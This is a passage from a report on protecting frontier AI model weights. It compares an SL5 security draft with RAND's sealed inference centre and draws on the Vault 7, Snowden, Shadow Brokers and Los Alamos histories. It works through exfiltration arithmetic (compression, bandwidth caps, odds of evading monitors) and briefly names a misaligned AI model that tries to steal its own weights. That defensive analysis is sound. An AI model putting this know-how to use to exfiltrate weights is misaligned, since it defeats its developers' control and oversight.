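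Compression also makes a theft harder to catch by shortening the transfer. If monitors have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues use this formula, which ignores that a busier thief may be easier to spot. The table applies it to the illustrative model with a 1% daily chance of detection. The compression ratios are relative to two bytes per parameter, the usual starting point, so the uncompressed file in the table is already half that size.

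| Copy of the weights | Size | Time at 100 kilobytes a second | Chance of escaping notice | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 2 terabytes | 231 days | 10% | 27 minutes |
| Compressed 16 times | 250 gigabytes | 29 days | 75% | 3 minutes |
| Compressed 100 times | 40 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 95% | 32 seconds |

So a cap that looks very safe when judged by the size of the full file may give the company only days or weeks before a smaller copy gets out. The company could lower the cap further. At 1 kilobyte a second, even the smallest copy would take more than a year to send, but the line would carry only about 250 tokens a second, which a few busy researchers could use up.

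The cap causes the most trouble when a company serves customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of 72 chips running the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 at full speed needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for its text, with each token packed into two bytes. At that rate, the illustrative 2-terabyte file could leave uncompressed in less than 17 days, and a large commercial service has many such groups of chips. A company would therefore struggle to keep a tight cap on machines that also run a mass-market product.

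To save capacity during internal research, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, summarising results before they leave the enclave, or moving systems that use a lot of data inside. A very capable model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models on the wider network would carry out.

The cap has two further limits. It does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the company has to control storage devices separately. It also cannot identify the source of a leak after the fact. Brown and colleagues favour doing that by hiding a digital watermark in each copy of the weights to record where the copy was and when. Their watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. They also trained a small model to resist compression, but this helped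 much less, making the model only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

### A working day under the draft

A researcher who wants to know why a new model sometimes makes up test results leaves their phone, watch and wireless headphones at the entrance to the red zone, because no wireless device may go in. The researcher then proves their identity in the chamber between the two doors. Two authorised people must be present in a red zone at all times, so a researcher who arrives early may have to wait for a colleague.

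Only staff at the highest of the company's five vetting levels may move around a red zone without an escort. Every desk on the SL5 Network is in a red zone, so either a large share of the research staff must qualify for a level meant for custodians of the weights, or the custodians will spend much of their time escorting colleagues. The draft's rule makes sense for a server hall that a few technicians visit, but it probably needs to change for an office full of researchers.

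The researcher's computer has a wired connection and no camera or microphone. Before using a public dataset, the researcher must send it through a separate staging area, where software looks for material that could corrupt a model and people examine whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

Writing ordinary code is less of a burden. On the wider network, the researcher can try out programs that have not been fully reviewed, as long as they run on confined machines with few privileges. The new model can write and run experiments there too. The design deliberately gives up some security for speed, because a company that had to review every experiment by hand would gain little from automating its research.

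Looking inside the model, however, requires access to the weights. Researchers usually do this by typing a few lines, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. The draft bans this interactive work in the enclave. The researcher has to write the whole program beforehand, wait for others to test and approve it, and have it cryptographically signed before it can run. A researcher might manage six attempts a day if approval takes an hour, but only one if it takes until the next morning, and a misspelt variable name can waste that day's attempt.

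At the illustrative cap, sending a 1-gigabyte file of results out of the enclave would take nearly three hours, even if nobody else was using the line, so it would be better for the researcher to have the program compute a summary inside. If a team at another site needs a copy of the model itself, the company must send it on an encrypted drive, and two people must authorise the transfer.

None of these steps is unusual in classified work. The burden comes from having to repeat them, and it is heaviest for researchers who study how models work internally, including those trying to make models safer.

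### Training across several sites, and other open questions

The rule that keeps each enclave in one facility could be expensive for companies that train a model across several data centres. During training, many copies of the model process different data and repeatedly exchange corrections to their weights, called gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one full set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up about 1.3 terabytes, and they assume a new set roughly every ten seconds. At 100 kilobytes a second, a single exchange would take 155 days.

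Some training methods send less data between sites. In one, called DiLoCo, each site trains alone and exchanges corrections only occasionally. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it on a small model with an exchange every 500 steps, traffic between two machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending that much would still take about 12 days at the illustrative cap.

Thiergart and colleagues mention a slower alternative, which they call speculative, where sites exchange corrections once a day on encrypted drives. The 1.3 terabytes would fit on one drive, but the delay might be a problem. With a step every ten seconds, the sites' models would drift apart for 8,640 steps between deliveries, about 17 times as long as in the DiLoCo test. The researchers have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, and do not know whether daily exchange would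 work even there.

They would rather have a secure network connection between enclaves but are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance line from the most capable states. Without such a connection, companies may have to train their most sensitive models on a single campus, where one power failure or attack could stop all of that training.

Other gaps in the draft are more basic. The drafters have yet to decide whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which would greatly affect a facility's design. They ask how to keep red zones from being exposed to each other through shared power, cooling and fire suppression. They doubt that a private employer can vet staff well enough without government help. They count a misaligned AI model as an insider that might try to steal its own weights, but leave specific defences against that to a later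 version.

### RAND's sealed data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, has a narrower scope. It describes a data center that would protect a trained model and be used only for inference, which means running the model to answer questions.

Five months earlier, Comer and Young (2026) had addressed a similar problem in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. (Steve Comer works at RAND.) They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre must perform, and cut every step and feature they could. Then they repeated the process. The resulting centre, which they compare to a factory, tolerates delays and runs intermittently. It has fixed software, custom equipment and no networking, restricts what anyone can physically bring in, and keeps very few people on site.

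RAND's August design lets data in and out, but through one-way links called data diodes. A typical diode is an optical cable with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Because the receiving end has nothing to transmit with, no software flaw can make data flow backwards. The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived.

A centre that answers questions needs one path for the questions and another for the answers. The diode on the incoming path keeps an attacker from extracting data through it, but a compromised machine could still try to hide pieces of the weights in the outgoing answers. RAND therefore also divides the system into strictly separated parts and controls the exchanges between them. Separating the machines that hold the weights more thoroughly from those that send the answers leaves an attacker fewer components to use for getting the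 weights out.

Engineers would check the most critical components with formal methods. They write a mathematical description of what a component may do, then prove that its design cannot do anything else. Testing covers only the cases someone thought to try, while a proof covers every case the description includes. The proof does not cover anything the description leaves out, such as a chip that someone altered at the factory. Proofs become much harder as a system grows, which is one reason to keep its features few. Engineers must also redo a proof when they change the component, so the method suits fixed software well.

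RAND says that such centres "can be built today with proven technologies". It sounds more optimistic than in its 2024 verdict on SL5 mostly because it has made the problem easier. It has left out the internet, the training of new models, constant software changes and most of the staff, which caused much of the difficulty.

The claim still deserves some caution. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so a customer who ordered a centre now would pay for engineering work before any construction. A month earlier, Gekker and colleagues, including several RAND researchers, had ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the field's most important priorities. Diodes and small proven components have long existed, but combining them in a working AI data centre would be new.

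There is already some demand for finished models on closed networks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude was among the few language models approved for the US Defense Department's classified networks, through a 2024 deal in which Palantir supplied the software platform and Amazon the cloud. The deal shows that a model can be useful without the public internet, but it provides little evidence about SL5, which requires much more than an ordinary classified network provides.

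RAND recommends its centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that their restrictions limit general use. Many customers want a model that can search the web, work in their own files and operate other software, all of which require live connections. Companies also update their services often, which in a sealed centre would require a planned replacement. An intelligence analyst who has a folder of documents and can wait a few hours would lose much less. Emergency response seems less suited to these centres, at least if the final design keeps the intermittent operation that Comer and Young chose in March.

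### What each design protects and what work it prevents

| | SL5 Task Force's draft | RAND's sealed centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, studying and using models inside a company | Running finished models |
| Main barrier to stealing weights | Enclave with a physical cap on outgoing data | One-way links and strict partitions |
| Protection of algorithmic insights | Research code stays on the isolated network | Covers only the methods contained in the running system |
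| Protection against sabotage | Signed code, screened data, supplier checks | Fixed software, proven components, limited physical access |
| Earliest date | 2028 or 2029 | Construction possible now, after detailed design |
| Work it rules out | Public internet service, interactive work on weights, perhaps training across sites | Training, frequent updates, general public service |

Comer and Young say that taking a general-purpose system and adding controls "has limited upside". They do not mention the SL5 draft, but the remark applies to it fairly well. The draft starts from a general catalogue of controls and is meant to secure a network on which people and AI models keep writing new programs, any of which could contain a mistake. But research requires trying new things, so a company cannot do it in a facility with fixed software. RAND's centre is likely to be more secure than the SL5 design,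 largely because it does less.

The security of RAND's sealed centre also depends on the site where the model was trained. If that site is only at SL3, a spy can steal the weights there without having to get past the diodes. RAND's design therefore makes most sense if the sites that handle the weights earlier are secured to something like the SL5 draft. By itself, it can still protect a government user's questions and answers and make tampering with the running model much harder.

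Both designs are weakest at protecting algorithmic insights. At the illustrative cap, a ten-page description of a training method would get out in about a third of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights. Against the most capable states, they expect companies to also need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and compartmentalised suppliers. The SL5 draft provides much of this for documents and code, but researchers still take what they have learned home with them.

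Neither design lets a company sell its best model to the general public. Outsiders can't reach any machine in the SL5 Network, so to offer a protected model over the internet, a company would have to keep another copy of the weights somewhere less secure, and thieves would target that copy. It could instead sell an older or smaller model and keep the newest one inside. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to become attractive once companies earn more from the research their models do than from serving customers. Until then, a company that moves its best model into an enclave loses the income from selling it, while competitors that stay online can keep selling theirs.

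## The theft of NSA and CIA hacking tools from classified facilities

The SL5 draft takes many of its rules from the US intelligence agencies, which have worked under such rules for decades and have still lost some of their most valuable files. Between 2013 and 2017, the public learned of three large losses, two from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and one from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Both agencies write software for breaking into computers. These hacking tools are more like model weights than missiles are, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, anyone who has the file can use them, and engineers need access to them every day.

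### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a group that publishes secret documents, began releasing files from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that builds hacking tools. It called the collection Vault 7. The leak contained nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget, and revealed previously unknown flaws in Windows, iPhone and Android software.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft of the agency's hacking tools the largest data loss in its history. It estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The range is so wide because the network kept little record of what its users did.

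The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer who had also helped administer one of the unit's servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague. In April he used his administrator privileges to restore his control of a project. The unit noticed, warned him and revoked its developers' administrator privileges, but it missed a session he had secretly left open. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, he used that session to regain his access, copy the unit's archives from the backups and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the stolen files to WikiLeaks from home.

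The CIA learned of the theft 321 days later, when WikiLeaks published stolen files. The investigators wrote that if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a Washington Post report that it also made the agency shut down some intelligence operations. Almost eight years after stealing the tools, Schulte received a 40-year sentence, which also covered child pornography offences. While in jail awaiting trial, he had used smuggled phones to email a reporter classified information about the CIA unit's network.

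### An accredited network with shared passwords

Schulte's network, known as DevLAN, had formal accreditation and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. Yet its users shared administrator passwords, could look at old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable storage. The unit had not compartmentalized most of its sensitive cyber weapons.

The CIA already had software to monitor users' activity on its main office network, but for the sake of speed it let teams run separate "mission systems" largely by their own rules. Its frequent security reviews also covered administrators of the main network but not administrators of mission systems. No single officer had the power to make sure that all of the agency's systems were secure, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure.

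The investigators blamed a rush to build cyber weapons and a culture that too often put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security. Frontier AI companies have at least as much reason to rush, and they recruit from a profession that is used to sharing code freely.

Their report became public only because prosecutors used part of it as evidence in court, as Sen. Ron Wyden's office explained in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Wyden wrote to the Director of National Intelligence that the lax practices did not seem limited to one part of the intelligence community, citing findings by the community's inspector general.

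The CIA investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the tools, which were in a DevLAN folder called Gold. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to steal. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when newer, easier-to-use ones were in Gold.

This is some of the best real-world evidence that a file's size can protect it, which is the idea behind capping outgoing data. However, it is still an inference from what WikiLeaks chose to publish. Size may also protect model weights less well than it protected Gold, because a thief can shrink weights in ways that would ruin a program.

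The material that got out came from a source code repository and an internal wiki. AI companies keep their algorithmic insights in similar places, so Vault 7 resembles the theft of research methods more than the theft of weights. The SL5 draft protects research methods less well than it protects weights.

Even so, the draft's rules would probably have stopped Schulte or exposed him much sooner. He acted after his colleagues had left, but under the draft's two-person rule he would never have been alone. The second person might not have understood what was on his screen, but Schulte would have had to risk being caught. Controls on storage devices would have been another obstacle, and logs that no single administrator could alter would have recorded what he did.

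The CIA had most of these measures available but did not apply them to a team in a hurry. The DevLAN case suggests that even government accreditation is weak evidence of security unless someone keeps checking what people do once the network is running.

### Snowden and the administrators

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, took mostly documents, which described how the agency collected phone and internet data around the world. He copied them from classified networks, carried them out on small storage devices and gave them to journalists, who began publishing in June 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later said he took about 1.5 million documents. Officials told The New York Times in December 2013 that they might never know everything he had taken.

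Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked in a guarded building on networks kept apart from the public internet. Those measures did little to stop someone whose work required broad access. Monitoring was weaker. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because the network there lacked the capacity to run it.

The NSA also had no general two-person rule for system administrators. Keith Alexander, then its director, announced one after the leak. He said the agency had about 1,000 administrators, and he later planned to replace about 90% of them with automation.

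The NSA struggled to carry this out even under intense public scrutiny. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency still did not consistently lock its server racks and had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access. An AI company that adopted a two-person rule could easily have the same trouble enforcing it.

If properly enforced, the rule would have made bulk copying much harder for Snowden, because a colleague would have had to approve it. A more thorough remedy is to let administrators run a system without being able to read what is on it. The SL5 draft aims to do this for weights, using chips that hide their memory from anyone who controls the host computer. This is harder for documents and code, which people have to read to do their jobs.

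### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA hacking tools online. Its most damaging release came in April 2017 and included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows and could help malware spread between computers. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

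Within weeks, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand ransom. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software and crippled multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread through stolen passwords as well as the NSA's tools, so the tools account for only part of that sum.

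Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so the security measure that failed can't be identified. Investigators looked at Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken NSA material home for some 20 years. They seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, equivalent to 25 copies of a 2-terabyte AI model, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on. Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, also took secret files home, and American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had stolen material from his computer. A third possible explanation, which Reuters reported in September 2016, is that someone at the NSA carelessly left tools on an outside machine during an operation.

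Strict control of storage devices, with searches at the door, would have given the NSA a good chance of catching either man, but it would not have protected tools left on an outside machine. A hacking tool has to be used outside the building, and each use risks letting the target copy it. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have captured them from an attack.

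Model weights differ from hacking tools in this respect, because a company can answer customers' questions without sending them the weights. But a company that rents space in many data centres puts copies of the weights in buildings it does not control, which is the nearest equivalent to the NSA's outside machine.

The aftermath of a weights theft could also be worse. Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue, and every computer that received the fix was safe from the stolen tool. A stolen model has no comparable fix, although it loses some value as better ones appear. The CIA investigators criticised the agency for preparing no packages to limit the damage if its tools got out, but an AI company would have less to put in such a package.

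### What Mythos did to classified systems

The most recent evidence comes from a test that Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described at a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026. He said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Economist repeated the remark, and social media users turned it into a report that AI had hacked the NSA.

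US agencies had used Mythos to probe their own networks, and no outsider had broken in, as Straight Arrow explained in *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said readers should not take the quotation literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats.

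On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder version, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and neither seems to have published any results since. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that this account rests on a single unnamed official.

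The public has only Senator Warner's memory of a general's remark and an anonymous official's correction. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of AI models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case. The official had reason to make the government's networks sound safer. The official's milder version is more likely to be right, because finding a flaw is usually a much smaller step than using it to take over a system, and a passing remark could easily leave the difference unclear.

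Several security specialists thought the alarm about Mythos was overdone. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams said that classified networks expose very little to attackers "because you first have to get on the network to exploit anything". His colleague Adrian Sanabria said that Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws. More than 100 security specialists and executives, who wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, wrote that Mythos was good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

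Williams's point is strong when the attacker is a remote hacker, but much weaker when the attacker is an insider like Schulte or Snowden, who were both already on the network. Sanabria's point offers little reassurance when the attacker is a state, because states have experts. If Mythos is not unique, an enemy could try the same thing without Anthropic's model.

Isolation also makes flaws slower to fix. Aaron Turner, also quoted by IANS, recommended extreme isolation for systems that staff cannot update as fast as AI can produce attacks. Rushed updates are also risky. According to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the network went down in November 2026, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the failure to work on fixing PHP, common website software. An AI company with an air-gapped network would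 face the same choice between leaving a known flaw open and risking the loss of a day's research.

### Do classified facilities fail often or rarely?

One could conclude from these cases that military-grade protection does not work. If the CIA cannot protect its own cyber weapons, an AI company that copies the CIA's rules will presumably lose its weights too. One could also argue that a few known disasters in a decade is a good record for agencies that are among the most heavily targeted organisations in the world.

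The Schulte and Snowden thefts give the second view some support, because both men were insiders. Guarded buildings and separate networks seem to have left would-be thieves with few options other than getting a job there, whereas the hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 did not need a job at the company. The Shadow Brokers may be an exception, as may the reported Chinese intrusions into CIA and FBI networks in December 2026, if those networks really were isolated.

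The rate of these thefts depends on which employees are counted. About 1.5 million people were eligible for top-secret information in 2013. If five of them stole files on this scale in a decade, that would be one theft for every 3 million years of work. Most of those people never had access to a whole archive, but the NSA's roughly 1,000 administrators often did. A single theft among them in a decade would be one for every 10,000 years of work, a rate 300 times higher. At that rate, a company with 100 employees who had similar access could expect one theft a century.

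That would be a very good result, but the sum includes only publicly known thefts, and Snowden, Schulte and the Shadow Brokers all wanted publicity. As with the AI companies, a short list of known cases is poor evidence that failures are rare.

Better evidence would have to come from a source that does not depend on the agencies' own alarms, such as defectors or captured files. Decoded Soviet cables, for example, exposed atomic spies whom wartime security had missed. Suppose an agency's monitoring caught 10 thefts and foreign sources revealed 8, including 4 that the agency had caught. The agency would have caught half of the thefts that the foreign sources revealed. If it also caught half of all thefts, there were about 20 in total, including 6 that neither source found. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, and the estimate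 would be too low if some thefts were hard for both sources to detect.

AI companies would learn more from a direct comparison. The same testers, with the same tools and the same number of weeks, could attack a classified network and a company at SL3, starting once from outside and once with an ordinary employee's access. If the classified network held out much better only against the outside attack, companies should copy its walls and air gaps but find other ways to protect against their own staff. The NSA may already have half of this comparison in its Mythos results, which would be far more informative if the agency disclosed whether the model began the test inside the network.

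## What secrecy and security rules cost research at Los Alamos

The NSA and CIA thefts show how military-grade protection fails. The best record of what it costs when it works comes from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and still looks after much of the American nuclear arsenal. Its scientists have argued about security rules since 1943, and in 2005 government auditors tried to estimate the cost of one long interruption to its work.

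### Compartments outside the fence, discussion inside it

The leaders of the wartime atomic programme handed it to the Army in 1942, partly because they thought the Army could best enforce secrecy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security and the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, relied on compartmentalisation. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between the project's sites without Groves's permission.

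Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wanted looser rules for his staff. He insisted on weekly talks where scientists discussed each other's problems, and he had some success in keeping the laboratory "as much an academic community as possible", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves tolerated this, so Los Alamos became a closed laboratory with few barriers inside.

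The openness probably mattered most in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from the project's reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised much of the staff around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. He could hardly have moved so quickly if the physicists, chemists and explosives experts had known nothing of each other's work.

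The physicist Richard Feynman later gave one of the few figures for how secrecy affected productivity at Los Alamos. A group of young Army technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to give them a lecture explaining the purpose of their work. They began inventing faster methods and solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of the gain must have come from practice and from Feynman taking over the group, and he may have exaggerated the story. But even a doubling would have been a large improvement from one lecture.

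### Szilard's complaint and Groves's defence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, thought that compartmentalizing information had nearly kept the United States from getting the bomb. He argued this in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the Army took over.

His main example dates from the autumn of 1940, when administrators stopped groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium's isotopes. Szilard wrote that his side had made the relevant measurements but had too little contact with Urey's to realise that the separated isotope could make a lightweight bomb. The US government learned this in mid-1941 from the British,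 whose physicists had been free to discuss both subjects together.

If Szilard was right, compartmentalization delayed the United States by up to about nine months. But in early 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out that a small bomb was possible, while American physicists, who could still talk freely then, had missed it. Szilard's example also dates from two years before Groves took charge.

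Szilard objected to secrecy between people on the same project, but not to secrecy towards outsiders. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he had urged physicists in 1939 not to publish their results on neutrons from fission, but the effort collapsed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to join in.

Many of the delays in Szilard's notes came from ordinary bad management. He counted four months lost to an engineering contractor that the scientists considered unfit for the job, and five lost when a committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. Another of his complaints is more relevant to compartmentalization. Du Pont, the chemical company building the plutonium reactors, would ask the Chicago scientists narrow questions, such as how far apart reactors had to be for safety. Scientists who saw only that question would make the most pessimistic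 assumptions they could and recommend ten miles. Szilard thought they would have answered very differently if they had been dealing with the whole problem, including the roads, railways and months of work that such distances required.

Szilard's technical forecasts were less reliable. He gave the reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and thought the same of the gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium, but both worked. The first large reactor shut itself down in September 1944 because a by-product of fission absorbed too many neutrons, but du Pont's cautious engineers had built in room for extra fuel, which got it running again.

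The Navy's uranium work is a better example of how compartmentalisation delayed research. The Navy had been developing its own enrichment method, thermal diffusion, largely cut off from the Army's project. In April 1944 Oppenheimer realised that this method could supply partly enriched uranium to the Army's plants. He told Groves, who ordered a thermal diffusion plant that was running by the autumn. Groves later admitted that he would have started much sooner if he had understood the method's potential. Secrecy was only partly to blame, though, because Groves had visited the Navy's laboratory in 1942 and had not been impressed.

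Groves believed that compartments made people work faster, and wrote in his memoirs that they made his staff "stick to their knitting". *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) explains that Groves knew the scientists were crucial but saw their work as one of many critical components. Most of the project's workers were building and running factories, and a pipefitter could do excellent work without knowing about fission. Groves also told everyone on the project to telephone him directly if they expected a delay of even one day. This let people bypass the compartments in an emergency, but only if they knew enough to recognise one.

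His defence is convincing for factories but much weaker for research, where nobody knows in advance which information will be useful. Feynman's technicians were doing something close to factory work, and even they did it better once they understood what it was for.

### What stricter compartments would have kept from Fuchs and Hall

Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. Fuchs was a German refugee who came with the British mission, and Hall was a Harvard graduate who arrived at 18. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

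Stricter compartments would have done little to limit what Fuchs leaked. He worked on the theory of implosion, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him see much of what he passed on. He had also worked on gaseous diffusion in New York before moving to Los Alamos, so he carried secrets from one compartment into another by changing jobs.

Hall worked on implosion experiments, and stricter rules might have kept him from learning as much about the rest of the bomb. They would also have reduced the overlap between the two men's reports. Soviet scientists had reason to fear that stolen plans were a trick, but they could compare reports from two sources who did not know about each other. Under stricter rules, they would probably have received a less complete account and trusted it less.

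Stricter secrecy rules would have prevented much of the open discussion that helped Los Alamos switch to implosion. Oppenheimer was probably right to allow that discussion in 1943, when the United States was trying to build a bomb before Germany did. The same choice would be less attractive to an AI company only a few months ahead of its rivals, because a single well-informed spy could wipe out the time that open discussion had gained.

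Better vetting might have helped more than compartmentalization, but Groves's security staff spent some of their effort on the wrong man, Szilard, who was easy to suspect because he argued openly with his superiors. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter proposing that the government intern Szilard for the rest of the war, and he kept him under surveillance until it ended. When security officials recommended stopping in June 1943, Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to the Department of Energy. Fuchs was quiet and hard-working, and he came to the project with British assurances that he was reliable.

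### The crackdown after the Wen Ho Lee case

In March 1999, after newspapers reported that China had stolen the design of an American warhead, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist who had worked on weapons software. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling classified files but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised to him.

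The Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos, stopped classified computing at its weapons laboratories for about two weeks that spring. It also tightened the rules on foreign visitors and began giving lie-detector tests to staff in sensitive jobs. Congress created a new agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), to run the laboratories.

In 2000 Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress, led an official investigation into the temporary disappearance of two classified hard drives and found that morale and productivity at Los Alamos had suffered badly. In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, concluded that the department's policies risked harming both its security and its science. Asian American academics had also called for a boycott of jobs at the laboratories over Lee's treatment. It is hard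 to say how much the rules themselves reduced output, partly because a wildfire had forced Los Alamos to close in May 2000.

In February 2001 a task force told the laboratory's managers that staff saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their science. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited this four years later in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (GAO, 2005) as evidence of a poor attitude to safety. The staff may have had that attitude and still been right that the requirements hindered their research.

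The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the lie-detector tests in a 2003 report. They considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than they thought likely in practice. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail, or 200 for every spy caught. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The Academies concluded that the tests were too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff. The department cut back its programme in 2006.

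### Two missing disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July the director suspended all work not designated as critical.

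Investigators eventually found that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for them, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the error.

Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted them in order of risk. All 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, had permission to resume by 18 August, and the 25 moderately hazardous ones had permission by mid-December. The other 18, which included work with nuclear materials or classified disks, mostly resumed between October and February. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began.

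The laboratory's supercomputers kept running for other sites, but for two months its own scientists could not use them for classified work. As a result, the simulation programme missed 3 of its 13 targets for the year. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not make 300 neutron generators because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a component. The Air Force learned that a part in its satellites' sensors had been recalled but could not discuss it with the Los Alamos engineers who had built the sensors. Visiting researchers at the laboratory's magnet centre had to fly home.

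Managers told GAO that almost all the major programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. The programmes did so partly by using overtime, cancelling less important tests, and leaving scientists less time to analyse results. Basic research seemed to suffer very little, but this may be because it has few deadlines to miss, and schedules don't show when a scientist drops a promising idea during a stand-down.

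Nobody knows what the stand-down cost. Los Alamos began recording the hours that staff spent on it only in January 2005, and said that reconstructing records for just the previous three months would take 16,000 hours and $1.6 million. It estimated the cost with a formula instead, and NNSA calculated an upper limit.

The two methods give very different results. Suppose a unit spends $10,000 a day on staff, with 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once the low- and moderate-risk work had resumed, Los Alamos would have counted $1,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down, while NNSA would still have counted the full $10,000. NNSA acknowledged that its figure was too high, and GAO thought the laboratory's was too low because it left out most administrative support.

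The laboratory spent about $2 billion in the 2004 financial year, which gives a sense of the scale:

| Estimate | Cost | Equivalent in days of the laboratory's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos's formula | $121 million | 22 |
| The same formula with all support costs | $155 million | 28 |
| NNSA's upper limit | $370 million | 68 |

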